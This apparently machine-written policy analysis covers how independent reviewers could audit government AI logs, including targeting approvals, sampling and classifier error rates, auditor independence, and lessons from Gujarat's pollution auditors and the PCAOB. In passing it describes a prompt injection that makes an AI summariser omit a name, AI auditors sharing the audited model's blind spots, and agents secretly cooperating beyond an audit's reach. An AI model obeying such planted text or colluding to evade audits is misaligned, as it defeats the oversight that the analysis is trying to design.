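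A harder problem is that the order itself may be unlawful, or may depend on a reading of the law that a court would reject. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, Alex Turner's proposal for how an AI company should review its own government contracts, recommends that a company facing "all lawful use" terms demand the legal memoranda behind the intended uses. A reviewer needs the same memoranda, and should state whose interpretation the finding relies on. Often the evidence supports at most a finding that the session complied with the order as the department's lawyers read the law, which is weaker than a finding that the session was lawful.

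For surveillance, the reviewer can count how many people's data a session processed, how many of those people were Americans, and how many were already under investigation. The last count can use a test from Turner's framework, which requires a human to have facts about a particular person, from a source other than the model's own output, before a model profiles them. Permission to analyse a whole nationality or dataset is not enough, even if it comes with a list of names. To apply the test, the reviewer checks whether the person's case file predates the first session about them and where its evidence came from.

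These counts can mislead in both directions. A session that translates a seized address book may process 5,000 names for a good reason, while an analyst who looks up a former spouse adds only one to the total. Nationality is also hard to establish from messages, because an American abroad may use a foreign phone number. The reviewer might have to investigate people to determine their nationality, even though the rule is supposed to protect their privacy.

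Whether a search breaches OpenAI's contract depends on the analyst's intention, which is even harder to see in the logs. A single search for an American could be a typing error, but that explanation is much less plausible for thirty searches by the same analyst, each made after a filter warning.

### Appropriate human judgment

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American standard for human judgment. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate".

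The vagueness is deliberate. The United States said in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) gave a less charitable explanation, that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". Both explanations may be right. A missile defence crew needs a different standard from a headquarters with a week to plan, but a reviewer can't hold anyone to a standard that changes with every case unless somebody has written down what it requires in that case.

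The directive mostly governs how the department designs and approves weapons. Three senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before the weapons enter service. The armed services must certify that operators are trained, and the controls must show clearly what the system is doing. A reviewer can check the signatures, training certificates and screens, but all of them could be in order even if an operator approved every target without reading anything. The directive also repeats the department's ethical principle that its staff "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This principle concerns conduct, but the directive again leaves "appropriate" undefined.

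The directive may well not cover the headquarters that bombed site 5. It excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, and a planning tool that ranks sites for an officer is probably not a weapon. Just Security considers it unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that propose courses of action. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department in June how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by such tools' recommendations.

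Congress is considering two changes that would help a reviewer. A House draft of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Because the Senate wording would change a rule about design into one about what people do, session logs would be direct evidence of whether they had followed it.

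On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). A new version may have replaced the 2023 text, though none appears to be public. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so that later changes cannot loosen them. But the published extract dates the directive only in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control refers to whatever "Department policy" requires. A reviewer might therefore have to judge the same session under two versions of the directive, or settle a dispute over which one applies.

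### How far people defer to a machine's advice

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person might have refused. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and it can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

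Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the comparison group, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

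This is encouraging, but an officer approving the two-hundredth target of the night may behave differently from cadets answering a survey, which typically took 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit. Fewer than half of those invited took part.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more over-reliance errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers may therefore check a model's advice less carefully when the model has excellent test results, so a reviewer shouldn't treat its accuracy as evidence of careful review.

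### What seconds per approval can show

The time an officer takes to approve a recommendation is easy to log, and it limits how much reviewing the officer could have done at that screen. It does not show how much the officer had prepared beforehand. A long time is also inconclusive, since an officer can open a recommendation, leave the screen and approve it an hour later.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals from an advocacy group, calls for a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. A reviewer could check such a rule automatically, and Major B, who took eight times the minimum, would pass. The rule might stop approvals that are faster than anyone can read, but software could satisfy it by making the officer wait five seconds before the button works.

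Turner's framework treats time per decision as one factor among several, including the complexity of the case, the quality of the information and the number of recommendations per reviewer. A high number of recommendations is harder to explain away, because an officer who receives 400 in an eight-hour shift has an average of at most 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. But that number still needs interpretation. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. The software may have replaced judgment, or it may have replaced only searching and copying.

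A better test is whether officers reject recommendations that later prove wrong more often than those that later prove right. If Major B rejects 3 percent of each, the major's review adds nothing, however long it takes. Few mistakes are discovered in real operations, but the headquarters can plant wrong recommendations in exercises. It could also apply the West Point design to a random sample of real cases. The officer would record a ranking before seeing the model's, and the log would show how often the officer changed it afterward.

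A reviewer who studies only approval times can also miss a more important choice, which is how confident the system must be before it recommends a target. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected combatants in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. The log should therefore show the required confidence level and who chose it.

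### How many sessions someone has to read

Suppose a department's log has 10 million sessions, and 100 of them break a rule that only a human reader can check. The share of violations, *p*, is 0.00001. As with random checks on network traffic, the chance that *k* random sessions include at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Setting this to 95 percent and solving for *k* gives:

*k* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

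The reviewer must read about 300,000 sessions and will find three violations on average. At five minutes a session, the reading takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work.

Now suppose the rule concerns Americans' messages, and the log's context field records which archive each session searched. Only 50,000 sessions used an archive that contains such messages, so all 100 violations must be among them. Violations make up 0.002 of these sessions, so the reviewer needs to read only about 1,500, which is 200 times fewer than without the context field. One person could read them in a little over three weeks.

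This works only if the field is reliable. If analysts choose the category themselves, those with something to hide may choose the wrong one, and their sessions will be left out of the group. Fields that software fills in, such as the archive's name, are the safest for narrowing a search. The reviewer should also spend part of the budget on sessions outside the group, in case the assumption used to define the group is wrong.

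### Using AI to read the logs

A classifier could check all 10 million sessions in place of a person. Suppose it catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of other sessions. It would flag 90 of the 100 violations, along with about 100,000 sessions with no violation, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. When violations are very rare, even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones, which is known as the base-rate problem.

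| Method | Sessions a person reads | Violations found | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all sessions | 300,000 | About 3 | 25,000 |
| Random sample of the group of 50,000 | 1,500 | About 3 | 125 |
| Every flag from all sessions | 100,000 | 90 | 8,300 |
| Every flag from the group of 50,000 | 590 | 90 | 49 |

The classifier is still useful. A reviewer who only wants a 95 percent chance of finding one violation could read about 3,300 random flags instead of 300,000 random sessions. But the classifier is much more useful after the context fields have narrowed the search, because within the group it produces only about 500 false flags, and roughly one flag in seven is real. Without the context fields, its false-flag rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 110,000 for half the flags to be real. For most departments, recording which archive a session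 searched will be easier than building a classifier that good.

A flag should only be a reason for a person to review the session. If the department treated flags as findings, about 100,000 people's sessions would wrongly come under suspicion. A reviewer who has seen a thousand false alarms might also dismiss a real violation. Planting a few invented violations among the flags would show whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

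The ten violations that the classifier misses may be the ones that matter most, particularly if they are all disguised in the same way. Planted violations help estimate how many it misses, but invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones. A classifier built on the same family of models as the one under review may also share its blind spots. An ordinary database query, such as a count of the different people each analyst profiled in a month, would detect surveillance spread over thousands of sessions better than a classifier that reads one session at a time.

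### Compliant, non-compliant, unable to conclude

A reviewer can reach different findings about the same session depending on the criteria used. Suppose the headquarters' rules require approval by an officer ranked major or above and a no-strike list no more than a day old.

| Criterion | Evidence about site 5 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A major or higher approved the strike | Major B's approval | Compliant |
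| The no-strike list was no more than a day old | The check used a four-day-old copy | Non-compliant |
| The approving officer exercised appropriate judgment | 40 seconds at the screen, and no record of earlier preparation | Unable to conclude |

A finding of non-compliance shows that someone or something broke a rule, but not who was to blame. The check on site 5 fell back on an old list after failing once, and the major may not have known this.

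"Unable to conclude" is an honest finding, but it could protect a customer that keeps poor records. The report should therefore state what was missing, who controlled it, and whether they had a duty to keep it. If they did, the missing record is itself a violation, so the customer gains less by losing it.

If a reviewer reads *n* random sessions and finds no violations, the true share of sessions with violations could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For a sample of 1,500 drawn from all 10 million sessions, that allows up to about 20,000 sessions with violations. If the 1,500 are drawn only from the group of 50,000, the limit is about 100 within that group, and the sample gives no information about the rest of the log. These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every violation. A reviewer who misses one in five needs a sample of about 1,900 to support the same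 conclusion.

A careful finding might read: "We read 1,500 of the 50,000 sessions that searched this archive in March and found none that broke the rule. Up to about 100 of the 50,000 may have broken it. We did not examine computers outside the declared system." If the sample had contained one violation, the best estimate for all 50,000 sessions would be 33, with a plausible range of one to about 190. An agency that called it "a single isolated case" would be claiming more than the sample shows.

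### Who receives a finding

A finding should go to someone who can fix the problem and to someone else who will notice if they don't. For the headquarters, that could mean the commander and a congressional committee with security clearances. If the reviewer discovers an ongoing violation, the commander should hear about it the same day, and the full report can follow.

Some of these channels may soon be required by law. The Senate's draft bill would require the department to report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Trump's memorandum also ordered a new policy, with reporting requirements, for AI in national security systems. But the department can report only the incidents it recognises, whereas a reviewer who samples ordinary sessions can find problems that nobody has recognised.

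The public needs a version without secrets. A summary can usually give the criteria, sample size, number of findings and remedy while leaving out targets, places and sources. For site 5, it might read: "In one session, a planning system used an out-of-date list of protected sites. The command has since made the list update automatically." Even this could reveal too much if it appeared a week after newspapers reported the strike on a clinic. The reviewer could delay the summary or combine findings from several commands. Exact totals can show how busy a headquarters was, so a range may be safer.

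The customer normally decides what is classified, which gives it a way to remove embarrassing passages. The reviewer can limit this by drafting the summary as a separate document from the start. The customer would have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to object to particular passages, and the published version would show where the customer had removed text. Committee members with clearances could compare the published version with the original and ask whether each cut protected a secret.

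### When the customer ignores a finding

A reviewer without a veto can't force anyone to act, so ignoring a finding must have consequences. Turner's framework tries to create them through disclosure inside the company. If the chief executive declines to act on a finding of non-compliance and a majority of the review body stands by the finding, the refusal is added to a count in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Before changing the review body's structure, the company must give those staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

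This makes it harder to hide a finding, but a count of refusals doesn't show how serious they were. Two refusals could concern late forms or unlawful targeting systems. The framework also treats the body's findings as legally privileged, so the company could use them to defend itself in court while withholding them from someone suing it.

A government version would do better to publish a short description of each rejected finding, with the customer's written reason and the date by which the customer had promised to respond. The next audit would begin with the unresolved findings. Individuals could rarely enforce the findings, because Trump's memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use but states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Congress has stronger means, such as withholding funding for a targeting system until the department has answered every finding about it.

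## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer who reads 1,500 sessions and reports a finding depends on other people throughout. Somebody chose the reviewer, somebody pays the bill, and somebody unlocked the room that holds the log. Whether the reviewer is independent depends on who those people are. Anyone can check this by asking who holds each of seven powers:

- appointing the reviewer
- paying the reviewer
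- dismissing the reviewer
- granting and revoking the reviewer's security clearance
- controlling access to the evidence
- setting the questions
- approving publication

A reviewer is independent of the vendor to the extent that the vendor lacks these powers, and the same test applies to the customer. A reviewer can be independent of one but not the other.

Some of the powers are more dangerous than others because of when a customer can use them. A first appointment usually happens before anyone knows what the reviewer will find, but a customer can revoke a clearance, withhold a file or block publication in response to a particular finding. A reviewer who expects this may soften the finding in advance, even if the customer never uses the power.

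A reviewer's independence depends partly on who sets the questions. If the headquarters that bombed site 5 asks only whether its log is complete, a reviewer could review the log thoroughly and never check whether anyone had authority for the strike.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a congressional committee hires an outside expert to review the Defense Department's use of a model. The table compares this expert with three other possible reviewers.

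| Power | Committee's expert | Firm paid by the vendor | Department's inspector general | Vendor's staff working with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Committee | Vendor | President, with the Senate's approval | Vendor |
| Pay | Committee | Vendor | Congress, through the budget | Vendor |
| Dismissal | Committee | Vendor | President | Vendor |
| Clearance | Department | Department | Executive branch | Department |
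| Evidence | Department | Vendor and department | Department, though the law gives a right of access | Department |
| Questions | Committee | Vendor | Inspector general | Vendor |
| Publication | Committee, after the department removes secrets | Vendor, after the same check | Inspector general, after the same check | Vendor, after the same check |

The committee's expert is not fully independent if the department can end the review by revoking the expert's clearance. The department might also say that its reasons are secret. Banning it from revoking reviewers' clearances would be unwise, because it will sometimes have good reasons, such as a leak. A better rule would let the department suspend the expert at once, but require it to justify the decision to an outside body and admit a replacement whom the committee chooses.

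The firm paid by the vendor, by contrast, may be willing to criticise the customer but reluctant to criticise the vendor, which can hire a different firm next year. The vendor also wants the customer to renew its contract, so it may not welcome a report that embarrasses the customer either.

An inspector general's independence depends on whose conduct is under review. A brigade commander cannot dismiss the inspector general, who can therefore report freely on Major B's 40-second approval. Reporting that the president ordered unlawful surveillance would be much riskier, because the president could dismiss the inspector general.

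Vendor staff who work alongside the customer, like OpenAI's cleared engineers, probably know the most but are the least independent. The vendor can dismiss them and the department can exclude them, so they would be better as witnesses than as reviewers.

### Grading control and shared technology

Besides grading evidence, Ghanem and Al-Bander score audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor and which components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system.

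| Score | Control of the auditor | Components shared with the audited system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model version, instructions, filters, tools and host |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, filters or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different vendor's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud |
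| 3 | Somebody else appoints and pays the auditor, who can enforce access | No shared model at all, and a separate route to the data |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. If a vendor won't disclose which components it uses, the audit can score at most 1 on the second scale.

The control scale covers appointment, pay, reporting line and access, but not clearance, dismissal or publication. The committee's expert could arguably have scored 3 the day before the department revoked the clearance. A government that adopts the scale should add these three powers.

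### When the auditor's AI makes the same mistakes

A foreign agent could hide an instruction in an intercepted message, telling any AI that reads it to leave a certain name out of its summary. If the reviewer checks the summaries with a model from the same family as the one that wrote them, the instruction may work on that model too.

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

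Suppose the audited model and the AI auditor each miss 10 percent of faults. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is 0.1. This is 1 percent when ρ = 0, 5.5 percent when ρ = 0.5, and 10 percent when ρ = 1, in which case the auditor catches no fault that the model missed.

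Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might hope. The effective number of auditors is the number of fully independent ones whose average result would be equally reliable. For *n* auditors it is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, two auditors count as 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. Three count as 1.5, nine as 1.8 and a hundred as 1.98. Adding more auditors never brings the count above two, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows.

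Buying models from different vendors reduces the correlation but may leave much of it. In one study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine language models from seven families judged other models' answers, and their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. The figure may not apply to auditing, which is a different task from judging answers, but it is still a good reason to give the most important checks to a person or a simple program. A database query can compare the date of a no-strike list with the date of a strike, and hidden instructions in a message won't change how the query runs. People share no software with the model, though they may find some of the same cases hard.

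### The 5.9 percent result

Ghanem and Al-Bander used the three scales to estimate how well various audits of an invoice-checking agent would work. In a conventional internal audit, the company's own audit team runs a second agent from the same model family on the provider's ordinary logs. They calculate that this audit would find 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect.

This figure comes from a model with assumed parameters, and nobody has observed it in a real audit. The calculation assumes that 90 percent of an agent's misses have causes that a second agent of the same family would share, so the second agent catches only 9.9 percent of the faults the first one missed. It also assumes that the internal team reports 60 percent of what the second agent catches, which reduces the figure to 5.9 percent. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The calculation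 leaves out anything the human auditors might find themselves, so it underestimates a team that does its own checking.

The audit could detect only two of the four kinds of fault in the example. It could not detect an operator rewriting the log or the two agents secretly cooperating, because ordinary logs would hold no reliable trace of either. This conclusion doesn't depend on the percentages.

### Is the lowest score the right grade?

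The argument for using the lowest score is that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. A vendor that controls the auditor can get any report signed, and a forged log will mislead even an honest auditor. The table shows the model's estimates for six kinds of audit. "Worst case" is the chance that the audit catches and reports the kind of fault it handles worst.

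| Auditor and evidence | Scores for control, components and evidence | Grade | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's appointee, separate technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, separate technology, attested logs | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
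| Outside firm, another vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Regulator's appointee, separate technology, attested logs | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

Averaging the scores would be worse than using the lowest one. The regulator's appointee with ordinary logs averages 2.3, even though an operator could rewrite those logs without the appointee noticing. Ghanem and Al-Bander tested all 64 possible combinations of scores and found that the average overstated the worst-case protection in 92.2 percent of them, while the lowest score overstated it in 26.6 percent.

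But using the lowest score as the grade also has problems. The internal team with separate technology gets a grade of 1 but does better than the outside firm, which gets a 2. Comparing scores is also partly arbitrary, because it hasn't been shown that a 2 for control is worth as much as a 2 for evidence. Multiplying the three scores overstated protection in 15.6 percent of combinations, less often than taking the lowest score did, but it understated protection more often.

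The worst case also matters most when someone is looking for a way to cheat. An honest agency looking for accidental errors should care more about the average fault. If the score on every scale starts at 1, switching to fully separate technology raises average detection by 19.2 percentage points but changes neither the grade nor the worst case.

The lowest score is therefore useful as a warning but unreliable as a pass mark. Anyone relying on an audit should ask for all three scores, which Ghanem and Al-Bander also want auditors to publish. The same reasoning applies to the seven powers. A reviewer may be free in six respects but not the seventh, and a customer needs only one effective way to stop a finding.

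How the internal team compares with the outside firm also depends on how often auditors report what they catch. The model assumes that the internal team reports 60 percent of what it catches and that an outside firm paid by the audited party reports 90 percent. If the internal team reported less than about 53 percent, the outside firm would do better. Economists have tested in the field how truthful paid auditors are in their reports.

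### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat created a system that requires heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost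 about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
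3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid more for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings in audit reports falsely showed compliance.

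The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, with auditors under the new system placing 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14 percent.

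Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the other factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

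The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They could not tell how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would win business. Without repeat readings, an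 auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

Given the trial's results, the model's 90 percent reporting rate for paid outside firms looks too high. Under the old system, about 44 percent of the engineers' readings exceeded the limit, compared with about 16 percent of the auditors'. The auditors therefore reported at most about a third of the violations. Under the new system, the same calculation gives at most about 86 percent. The comparison with the model isn't exact, because an auditor who never took a reading hadn't found a violation to report.

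Pollution is easier to check than the lawfulness of a search, because two honest engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings, while honest reviewers could disagree about whether Major B showed appropriate judgment. Paying reviewers to agree might make them avoid difficult findings, so an accuracy bonus should cover only facts that a second reviewer can settle, such as whether a warrant was in force.

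### Financial auditing since Enron

The United States has tried a different remedy in financial auditing, a board that oversees the auditors. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Enron chose and paid Andersen, as companies normally do with their auditors. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The board sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

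The act restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea. American financial auditing therefore has something like Gujarat's repeat readings, but not its random assignment or central fund.

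PCAOB inspectors count an audit as deficient if the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026) reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the latest results for the six largest firms, published on 13 August 2026, are much better than earlier ones.

| Firm | Deficient in 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
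| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8 percent in 2025, down from 20 percent the year before. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

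These rates don't describe audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose riskier ones. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The figures can't show how much harm the payment arrangement does, because there is no comparison group of auditors paid by someone else. The Gujarat trial is much better evidence on that question. The inspections do show that many auditors fall short even when they know an inspector may check their work.

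### Who oversees the inspectors?

The sudden improvement has caused an argument about the inspectors themselves. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, puts the probability that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them, all in secret. The Big Four's inspection reports all carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some findings, but admits that this is speculation.

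EY offered another explanation, telling Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* adds that the board's new members took office only after the 2025 inspections. That timing is good evidence against the suspicion that the new members softened the inspections, but it doesn't address Kramer's suspicion about what happened to the draft reports, which the new board approved in mid-2026.

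Outsiders cannot settle the argument because the drafts are secret, but the PCAOB's position in 2026 shows why people are having it. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit funded by fees on public companies and brokers, so the audit firms do not control its income. However, the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. The SEC removed four of the five board members, and on 30 January 2026 it announced a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* (2026) called the appointments a shift towards "industry-friendly" priorities. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the 2026 budget fell by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million and the chair's pay by 52 percent.

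CFO Brew (2026) reported that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, described the cuts as "a crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms. His concern is fair, because a regulator that answers to nobody can impose needless costs, but the same controls would let the SEC discourage findings it disliked.

The PCAOB survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, but its rules are now lighter. In August it planned to close the office that represents investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). It then eased its standard for how audit firms control the quality of their own work. The SEC approved the change on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026). But the board also reorganised its enforcement staff in November into five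 new units, one of them named "super intelligence", according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

An inspector of auditors therefore needs the same scrutiny as the auditors. For the PCAOB, control over payment is the least worrying of the seven powers. The SEC's powers to dismiss the board and to review findings before publication matter more.

### Safeguards proposed for AI auditors

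*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. It proposes that outside experts verify the companies' claims about safety and security. Several of its authors work for organisations that already test AI companies' models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain from more auditing.

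The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and says that the top two are not yet feasible.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose the following:

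- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
- People who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, must wait for a period first.
- Researchers urgently explore ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.
- A nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

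Disclosure looks like the weakest of these. Everyone in Gujarat already knew that the factories paid the auditors, and the reports were false anyway. Standard terms could do more, depending on what they contain. Gujarat's old rules limited how long an auditor could stay with a factory, but the factory still chose the next one. Terms that stop the audited party from choosing its auditor would have much better evidence behind them than terms that only regulate how it chooses.

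Kramer points out that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from EY, the firm whose results improved most. There is no public evidence that any of them acted improperly, but a waiting period or a published record of who stepped aside would have made the results easier to trust. Long waiting periods may be impractical in AI auditing while so few people have the skills.

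The trial in Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid should be central to the plan, rather than one of the things to explore. AI companies could pay into a pool that gives randomly assigned auditors a flat fee, which would copy the tested design fairly closely. The companies would still bear the cost, but none could reward its own auditor.

There is also good support for overseeing the auditors, provided that the overseer repeats some of their work. Brundage and colleagues want government to give final approval to the overseer's standards, which may be reasonable for audits of companies. But when the audit covers a government's use of AI, the government would be approving the standards for its own audit. It would be safer for a legislature or a court to approve them.

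The proposal also applies mainly to companies that develop AI. It recommends that governments require such audits when they buy AI for areas like health and defence. The audits would help them judge a vendor, but would not show whose messages a government analyst had used the AI to summarise.

A government could adapt the Gujarat design by keeping a list of perhaps ten organisations with the necessary clearances and assigning one to each deployment by lottery. A fund under the legislature's control would pay a flat fee, and a second organisation would re-read a random fifth of the sessions that the first had examined. The list is the weak point, because organisations with top secret clearances often sell other services to the defence department they would be reviewing, which could punish an unwelcome finding by giving the next contract to somebody else. The department could do this without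 any of the seven powers, so organisations on the list should have to give up other work for the departments they review.

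## Which bodies could do the reviewing

No US body has the job of reading the logs of government AI systems, but several do related work and could take it on. The table compares these bodies and the European authorities that supervise police and border AI. All of them have to leave secrets out of what they publish.

| Candidate | Appointed by | Paid by | Dismissed by | Clearance | Power to demand logs | Technical skill | Freedom to publish |
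|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's AI office | Defense secretary | Department | Defense secretary | Department | Sets policy, but other units hold the logs | High, but few oversight staff | Needs the department's approval |
| Defense Department's test office | President and Senate | Congress, through the department's budget | President | Department | Right to test data and related records | High for weapons | Yearly report to Congress |
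| Department's inspector general | President and Senate | Congress | President | Executive branch | Right of access, which the secretary can sometimes block | Mainly audit and investigation | High |
| GAO | President and Senate, after congressional leaders suggest names | Congress | Congress | Executive branch, for the most secret programmes | Right of access; can sue, except over intelligence | Some specialists | High |
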